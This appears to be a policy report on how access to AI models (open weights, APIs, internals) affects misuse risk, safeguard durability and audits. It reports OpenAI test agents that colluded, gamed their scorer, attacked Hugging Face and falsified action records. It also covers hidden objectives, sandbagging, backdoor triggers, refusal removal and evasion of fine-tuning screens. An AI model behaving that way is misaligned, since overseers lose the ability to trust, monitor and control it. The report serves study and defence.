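According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, have accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks also called a proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Mishcon de Reya observes that a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. The firm thinks smaller developers should be exempt, but that AI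 companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

All three measures would probably suit Anthropic. It sells access to closed models, and two of the measures would slow Chinese companies that offer cheaper models. But it opposed the ban, which would have protected it from those companies more directly. Its financial interest is a good reason to have someone else choose the thresholds and run the tests, but it isn't evidence of whether capability is the right thing to measure.

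### How distillation spreads capability

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, discards the bad answers and trains a "student" model to imitate the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small academic example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

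Output probabilities make this more efficient. Suppose the medicines model has to choose the next word in "Please ask your", and gives "pharmacist" 70%, "doctor" 25% and "nurse" 5%. A student that sees only text learns from the one word $w$ that the teacher happened to pick, while a student that sees the probabilities can learn from all three at once. If $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, training reduces one of these errors:

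$$L_{\text{text}}=-\log q(w) \qquad L_{\text{probabilities}}=-\sum_k p(k)\log q(k)$$

With enough samples, the text alone gives the student model the same information on average. Withholding probabilities therefore can't prevent distillation, though it increases the number of samples needed.

Collecting a model's outputs for distillation is still cheap by the standards of AI development. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens (both figures are invented), 13 million exchanges would cost $390,000.

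On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency published an advisory about six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models and said companies spread requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

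China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, the state-run *Global Times* reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The American agencies accepted that distillation is common and often legitimate, but objected to its scale and to companies getting round the terms of use.

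People who train models dispute how much distillation matters. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) of Zyphra, an AI company that also uses distillation, argues that it mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model then learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that this can work without any example reasoning at the start, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write examples, as American companies do, though that would cost more.

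In *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), Lambert agrees that distillation is becoming less important, but thinks it helps a lot when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead. He doubts that Anthropic's Fable 5 contributed much to Kimi K3, although the agencies listed it among Moonshot's sources. The dates support his doubt, since customers could use Fable 5 for only three days in June before the government order took it offline for nearly three weeks, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 by late July.

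The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but the technical objections make their word "core" look too strong. Cutting off distillation would probably slow Chinese developers, particularly in new fields, but not stop them. Even Amodei thinks distillation can only bring them to within a few months of the leading American models.

Distillation weakens any rule that protects weights but not outputs. It also makes compute thresholds less reliable, because a student model can gain abilities from a teacher model without the training compute that the teacher needed. A developer can leave the teacher's refusals out of the student's training data.

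Companies that host models can look for distillation because the requests pass through their computers, but their legal position is less clear. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks their strongest claim would usually be for breach of contract, although a contract doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it.

Countermeasures can also hurt honest customers. The American agencies suggested that hosts subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The medicines firm might send 100,000 similar questions to find out how often its product gives a dose, and a host could easily mistake this for distillation. If the host secretly made the answers worse, the firm would be testing a different model from the one its patients use.

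### Misuse by the public

A criminal can misuse a model only if it is capable enough and the criminal has some way to use it. The risk of misuse therefore depends heavily on outside access, but also on capability. A harmless model stays harmless however many people download it, unless someone can train a dangerous ability into it.

Among capable models, access makes a large difference because a company that hosts a model can turn away a suspicious customer, while one that publishes the weights can't. Use-based law applies in both cases in principle, but it mostly punishes people afterwards, which does little good if the crime is a biological attack. A company-based law could make a large developer responsible for publishing a model, but it wouldn't apply to a student model from a developer too small to be covered.

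### A misaligned model inside its own developer

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how little public access can matter when a model itself causes the harm. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to test its models' hacking skills. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test used a publicly released type of model and an internal one.

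METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents were accidentally given impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another through shared software. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised large projects to fool the program that scored their work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

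About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, more than to steal answers. Some recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. The agents also found a way to falsify records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

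A law about open weights would have made no difference to the attack, and mandatory testing before release might not have helped either, because the attack happened during a test. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test and took around ten days to identify the problem. A rule for large companies fits this risk better, since it could require secure test environments, human supervision and prompt incident reports.

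Outside access mattered afterwards, when other people wanted to know what had gone wrong. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, but the investigators reported that, apart from any marked exceptions, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

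The investigation also excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. They can't find this out with a customer's account. OpenAI let the July investigators in voluntarily, but another company might refuse.

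### A state's secret model

The model Amodei would consider most dangerous may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A testing requirement triggered by public release wouldn't apply to it, and an American law based on company spending wouldn't cover the laboratory that built it. Rules on how the model is used would have to be enforced by the same government that wanted to use it for surveillance or war.

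Access to the finished model matters very little here compared with access to what goes into it. A government can buy or smuggle chips, steal weights and training methods, or collect outputs from foreign models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers have already collected outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents. Both companies had kept the weights of their leading models closed.

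Chip controls are easier to enforce than controls on files because chips are physical and scarce. Their effect depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, and better training methods keep reducing that amount. They also address the danger from only some governments. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells models for American government and defence work, so Anthropic's argument is about which states should have powerful AI. The law firm accepts that the argument may be right as American policy but doesn't consider it a safety argument.

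### Concentrated power

Restricting access reduces misuse, but Howard and Pope argued that it also concentrates power further. Testing a model more thoroughly doesn't help with this, because a perfectly safe and obedient model could be very useful to someone who wanted to take control of a government.

Selling API access or publishing weights narrows the gap between a company's staff and everyone else, but neither gives the public a fair share of the chips needed to run millions of copies. A rule could limit how large companies use their internal models and require them to report that use, which might help more than publishing last year's weights. But Pope's worry about a panel with a veto would apply to any agency that had to approve every leading model.

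Keeping a model closed can also limit a government's power. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes how the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic could object because it supplied the model and set its terms. If the Pentagon had downloaded the weights, it would not have depended on a supplier. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much one trusts private companies to make such decisions, and another company may well allow these uses.

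### Why access still matters

A company could host one copy of a model and publish the weights of another. The two copies would have the same test scores, training compute, developer and permitted uses, so none of these criteria would distinguish them. But if the model later turned out to be dangerous, the company could withdraw only the hosted copy.

Amodei's proposed tests can show how dangerous a model's abilities are and may show whether a safeguard works, but two models with the same results may still need different rules.

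A regulator can use a capability threshold to decide when to act, but access still matters because it affects who could cause harm and who could stop it. Suppose a model crosses a threshold for hacking skill. If only the developer uses it, the regulator can require better containment and supervision. If customers use it through an API, the regulator can also require the company to vet them, watch for misuse and keep the ability to shut the model down. If the company plans to publish the weights, the regulator has to decide what to do before the release, because none of those requirements will bind people who download the weights.

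The company-based approach has the same limitation. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's own processes fail, rather than to drug makers, whose products generally don't change after shipment. The bank comparison fits a hosted model, but once a model is published, the company can't change the released copies, just as a drug maker can't change drugs it has shipped. Other people can still modify those copies and make them more dangerous.

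They also admit that regulating a few large companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leading ones, and they have no very good answer for that situation. They write that strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. AISI's results suggest that such a spread is now close for hacking abilities.

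## Whether safeguards last when users can change the model

If a developer could build a safeguard that no user could remove, much of the case for guarding weights would disappear. Filters around a hosted model don't protect a copy that someone has downloaded. People can also cheaply remove the refusals that training puts into an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to thousands of text models altered to remove them. The remaining defences are meant to limit what a model knows or make it harder to retrain, and researchers have tested several by attacking their own models.

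### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that refuses to explain something still has the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with that material removed.

Running a good classifier over hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computing, so the team designed a two-stage filter. They first used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A simple program searched the training data for those terms and kept about 92% of the documents without further review. A small classifier then screened the rest to determine which to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

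In practice the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main phase of training, both of its filters dropped every document the word list caught, or 8.4% of the total. Only the milder filter used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

To measure the effect, the team used a public multiple-choice test on biology that overlaps with weapons research but is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, against 25% for guessing, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on tests of general knowledge did not drop.

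The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred, often far fewer.

That is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think finding good data would be harder, since the public biology test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. That difficulty would probably stop a lone amateur but wouldn't stop a government.

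Filtering training data also does little when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. The researchers point out that a person who can find the paper can read it without a model's help, but a novice may not understand it. A capable model that searches the web could also find the paper and explain it.

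The models in these experiments were much weaker than today's leading ones, and they only answered test questions. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless science it learned. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, such as a laboratory method, but not for general tendencies like rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. If they are right, a developer can use filtering to keep a model from learning some virology, but not to make its refusals permanent.

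### Training a model to resist tampering

Other defences start with a model that already has the knowledge and train it to resist misuse. One of the best earlier methods, circuit breaking, tries to scramble the model's processing of harmful text. Let $h$ be the activations before this training and $h'$ the activations afterwards. In simplified form, the training reduces

$$L = \underbrace{\lVert h'-h\rVert}_{\text{harmless text}} + \underbrace{\max(0,\cos(h',h))}_{\text{harmful text}}$$

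The first term keeps the activations the same on harmless text. On harmful text, the second turns them at right angles to their original direction, so later layers can't use them in the normal way.

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model and compared the result with filtering. The two defences worked about equally well against ordinary questions. Circuit breaking failed quickly under fine-tuning, even when the training text came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with biological threats. An attacker wouldn't need dangerous data to remove such a safeguard, and the firm with the medicines product could destroy it by accident while training the model to write better leaflets.

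A stronger version of circuit breaking adds latent adversarial training, in which the trainers disturb the activations to provoke unwanted answers and then train the model not to give them. Overall, it did about as well as plain circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues left out a third method, TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. TAR needs a lot of computing power, and in earlier tests it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

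The one advantage of circuit breaking over filtering was that models trained with it couldn't answer the biology questions even when given the abstract, so the two defences work better together than either does alone. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

The team also tried training a model on false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. They used another model to rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed the rewritten versions into the training data. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The rewritten documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

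Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can at best hope to make that fine-tuning too burdensome for most people.

### A removable part for dangerous knowledge

Filtering virology out of the training data gives everyone a model that lacks that knowledge, including vaccine laboratories that need it. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but Anthropic considers this too expensive for leading models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic.

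One method adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. The training changes the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes that knowledge.

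The team measures how much knowledge remains with a "compute ratio", which compares each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.5 for virology means that a model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one did halfway through its training.

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as never training on it, and general performance hardly changed. The removal also held up well when the model was fine-tuned on the dangerous material. MaxEnt, a method for erasing a subject from a finished model, did much worse. Fine-tuning restored almost all of the knowledge, which suggests that MaxEnt had only suppressed it.

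Modules also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. A developer can't label every document on the internet correctly, so the team removed the labels from half of the training data. The filter then missed the unlabelled virology documents. In the modular model, the virology module still learned much of their content, and deleting the module removed more virology knowledge than filtering had.

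The team tested the method on seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With the virology module removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size at virology, but they still outperformed the smaller models. A regulator would want to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and its absolute ability matters more for that than the gap between it and an ordinary model.

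Someone who downloads the complete weights gets all the modules, so the method protects a published model only if the developer deletes the dangerous modules before release. The developer could host the full version for approved laboratories and publish the reduced one. A missing virology module would be harder to replace than the code Microsoft left out of DialoGPT, because people would need suitable training data and the knowledge to use it.

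The research is preliminary. The team measured how well models predict text and hasn't yet worked out how to turn a modular model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products, but when it called for mandatory testing in July, it cited this work as a promising way to make open models safer.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that the model's trained refusals would fail and tried to find out how much harm it could do without them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but too little computing time to build such a model from scratch. They removed the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model and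 used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was worse than o3 at hacking.

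According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed these results and agreed that even the retrained model didn't reach the High level, and OpenAI published the weights.

This kind of test suits the problem better than counting the harmful requests a model refuses on release day, but it leaves some doubt about how much danger the release added. Wallace and colleagues gave the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models no comparable extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. On the other hand, the test covered only the training methods OpenAI had in August 2025, and people can still download the model and try newer methods. OpenAI also designed the test, ran most of it and decided what to do about the results.

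OpenAI also filtered its training data, cutting several biology datasets by about half, but with much less success than O'Brien and colleagues. Its o4-mini model, which had similar general abilities but hadn't had this cut, did about as well on the biology tests as the filtered model once OpenAI had removed the refusals from both. Half a dataset may still give a large model plenty to learn from. It is hard to be sure, because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how.

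### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most informative recent case because it is close to the leading models. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking during training. According to Maier, it traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

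It then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of its choosing. Moonshot counted a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

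| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is useful evidence that removing the material had an effect. The share of tasks the model couldn't solve doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Few developers publish such a comparison, and Moonshot did so despite its interest in showing the highest possible score.

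But the released model kept most of its new ability. Without the removal, it would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Hacking may therefore be much harder to filter out than virology, since finding a flaw in a program requires many of the same skills as fixing one.

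An attacker can also make up for some of the loss by trying more often. Suppose that all tasks were equally hard and that each attempt had an independent chance of success. Going from three attempts to six would square the failure rates:

$$0.095^2 \approx 0.009 \qquad 0.19^2 \approx 0.036$$

The two versions would then solve 99.1% and 96.4% of the tasks, and the gap would shrink from 9.5 points to 2.7. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap would close more slowly in practice. The removal also makes little difference to an attacker who can download the DeepSeek model, which scored higher than K3.1 Pro on the same test.

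These scores describe the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone had tried to train the missing skills back in, so they don't measure durability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the training data from the beginning, so their results give little reason to expect that Moonshot's cut would survive fine-tuning.

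Moonshot's scores also come from its own test. Outsiders can now examine the released model, but they can't check the comparison without the unfiltered version. In UK AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 despite the removal, although neither model completed the hardest simulated network.

Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open weights from pushing hacking ability beyond what already existed. It also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal may have served that aim, but it didn't make the model safe to give to a criminal.

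### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

A company that hosts fine-tuning can check the customer, the training data, the finished model and how people use it. In 2025, OpenAI's guide to its fine-tuning service described automated screening of training files, followed by tests of the tuned model. If the model failed too often in any of more than a dozen categories of harm, OpenAI blocked the customer from using it. When customers tuned OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft scanned the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, then held simulated conversations with the tuned model before releasing it to the customer.

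These checks should catch a careless customer, or one who uploads openly harmful examples. They are less reliable against someone who knows about them. In the GPT-4 experiment cited by Williams and colleagues, Halawi, Wei and colleagues got a fine-tuned model past data inspection, safety tests and output filters. The model then acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues argued that checking individual examples can't be enough, because a dataset can teach something that none of its examples reveals. A host would have to judge the whole dataset, or watch how the customer uses the finished model and withdraw it if necessary.

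Customers can also make a model less safe without meaning to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or politics, but the tuned model's answers to open questions unrelated to programming sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

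In another version of the data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant supplied the same flawed code. Training on this version didn't produce the wider change, so the context of the examples mattered as well as the code. One plausible explanation is that the first dataset trained the model to act like an assistant that harms its users, and this behavior carried over to other subjects.

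A host could easily miss this. A scan for violence or hate would not flag a program that handles passwords badly. The tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so it could pass a test that only counted refusals. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so it would seem normal to a tester who didn't know the phrase.

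Later work found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. Some gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. This matters for the medicines firm because it might build its training data from old replies to patients. A few careless replies among a thousand good ones would probably have a much smaller effect than these deliberately bad datasets, but the firm might not notice a change because it would have no reason to ask its pharmacy assistant about unrelated topics.

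Emergent misalignment may be easier to repair than to detect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a team at OpenAI found patterns in the activations that accompanied it, and further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. A firm that tunes a downloaded model can look for such patterns itself if it has the skill, but a customer that tunes a hosted model has to rely on the host to do so.

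Hosting therefore protects better against deliberate misuse than against accidents. An honest firm can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards whether it holds the weights or fine-tunes through a host, and the host will help only if it tests the tuned model on subjects unrelated to the training data.

### Which safeguards depend on the provider

The experiments support different answers for different safeguards.

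| Safeguard | Does the provider have to keep the weights? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and account monitoring | Yes | Someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out |
| Trained refusals | Yes, if the user is determined | People can remove them cheaply |
| Circuit breaking | Mostly | Resists many prompts, but even harmless fine-tuning undoes it |
| Screening of fine-tuning | Yes | Stops obvious misuse, but researchers have got past it |
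| Filtering from the start of training | No, within the limits tested | Small models resisted 10,000 steps, but could use information supplied by the user |
| Deleting a module before release | No, within the limits tested | About as durable as filtering in experimental models |
| Removing hacking material late in training | Unknown | Moonshot's scores are for the model before any tampering |

The more durable methods all remove knowledge, and even these have worked only in small models and against limited attacks. Supporters of restricting weights are right that, for most safeguards on the strongest models, protection depends on the provider. Opponents reasonably reply that a model that never learned dangerous information needs less protection. The evidence for this is stronger in biology than in hacking.

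A test for a particular model should begin by setting the attacker's budget for computing, data and expert help. A team with that budget would then try to restore the dangerous ability, and the resulting model would face realistic tasks with web search and relevant documents available. Where the developer also has an unfiltered version, testers can calculate how much of the lost ability came back:

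$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{after attack}}-s_{\text{released}}}{s_{\text{unfiltered}}-s_{\text{released}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score on the dangerous tasks. If an attack raised K3.1 Pro's score from 81% to 88% (an invented figure), the recovery would be 7 divided by 9.5, or 74%, which means the safeguard would have lost most of its effect.

A low recovery isn't enough, because K3.1 Pro's recovery would be zero if it stayed at 81%. The score after the attack also has to be below the level the testers consider dangerous. A fair estimate of marginal risk would require running the same attack on the best models people can already download, which OpenAI didn't do for gpt-oss.

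A successful attack would show that the safeguard can fail at the budget tested. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, since a better team or a new training method might still succeed. A company that hosts its model can repeat the test every few months and tighten its safeguards if the result changes, but if it has published the weights, it cannot fix the copies that users have already downloaded.

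## Whether access to a model's internals improves audits and control

OpenAI could test gpt-oss thoroughly because it had the weights, its own training methods and as much time as it wanted. External evaluators usually get only account access for a limited time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangers such as deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. They wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Most evidence about those methods therefore comes from open models or from developers examining their own.

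### What each level lets an evaluator establish

Prompting can prove that a model has a fault but not that it lacks one, because nobody can try every possible input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' political views. An auditor with black-box access can ask the same question as a conservative and as a liberal, then compare the answers. An auditor with access to the activations can train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If no probe can do so, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than many matching answers. A successful probe doesn't show that the model panders, since the model may encode a user's politics without using them in its answers. A probe can also fail because it is badly built.

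A gradient search for inputs that make a model fail can find nonsense strings that no human tester would type. Auditors without access to a model's internals can get some of this benefit by running the search on an open model and trying the results on the closed one. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model hides or refuses to use. If a little training brings out a skill, the model almost certainly had most of it already. Documents showing what the developer tested also help, because auditors can then focus on what the developer didn't test.

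Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels to help define the "appropriate" access that an EU code of practice calls for.

| Level | Access to the model | What an evaluator can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, with the model's written reasoning visible, filters that can be switched off, and a version without refusal training | Obvious dangers, and roughly what the model can do | Faults that the evaluator's prompts don't trigger |
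| AL2 | Output probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and filter responses as well | Rarer behaviour, and abilities behind the refusals | Most of what happens inside the model |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions and the filters themselves as well | Information the model holds but doesn't express | Whatever current tools can't interpret |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at every level, and more at AL3, because an evaluator can't use gradients well in a week.

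Even AL1 gives an auditor much more access than a customer gets. An audit report that mentions only "black-box access" does not show whether the auditor tested the model without its safeguards or the ordinary product, and the two tests measure different things.

### The case for testing behaviour

A model does harm through its answers and actions, which evaluators can measure directly by prompting it. Testing the finished product also covers the filters, tools and instructions around the model, which an auditor studying only the weights could miss. Evaluators can repeat a test after every update and run it on models from different companies. A judge can understand the results without knowing interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders.

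Google took a strong version of this position in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and "always" is hard to defend. But neither they nor Charnock and colleagues propose replacing behavioural tests. Charnock and colleagues treat black-box access before release as the minimum and other forms of access as additions to it.

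The attack on Hugging Face gives this side some support. OpenAI already had a monitor that read its deployed models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running during the test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, OpenAI could have stopped the attack without examining the model's activations.

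Behavioural tests are closest to real use only if the model behaves the same way during testing as it does outside it. They also have to trigger the behaviour auditors are looking for, which is difficult if the model conceals it.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model (the program that scores answers during training) would score highly, whether or not the user would want it. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

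Three teams had the weights and the training data, and they found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

This result is suggestive, but it comes from one model and four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would be the API team one time in four. It is also unclear how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. The model had learned about reward models partly from documents written for the experiment, so a team that could search those documents had a shortcut that might not be available in an ordinary audit.

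UK AISI used a second game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the largest follow-up, and its results favour prompting. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours at the end of each investigation. The table shows how often one of the ten was right.

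| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

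Only the last row needs access to activations. Other white-box tools did better than honesty steering, but none matched the three best black-box tools. These white-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse using them than using chat alone.

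Results for individual models are more mixed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It did so in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed patterns related to AI governance, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but when the model was made to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

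Part of the problem was the investigator agent, which often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. White-box tools also produce a lot of noise. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A stronger agent or a patient human might do better with the same tools. The hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, so they may leave clearer traces than faults that develop over a whole training run.

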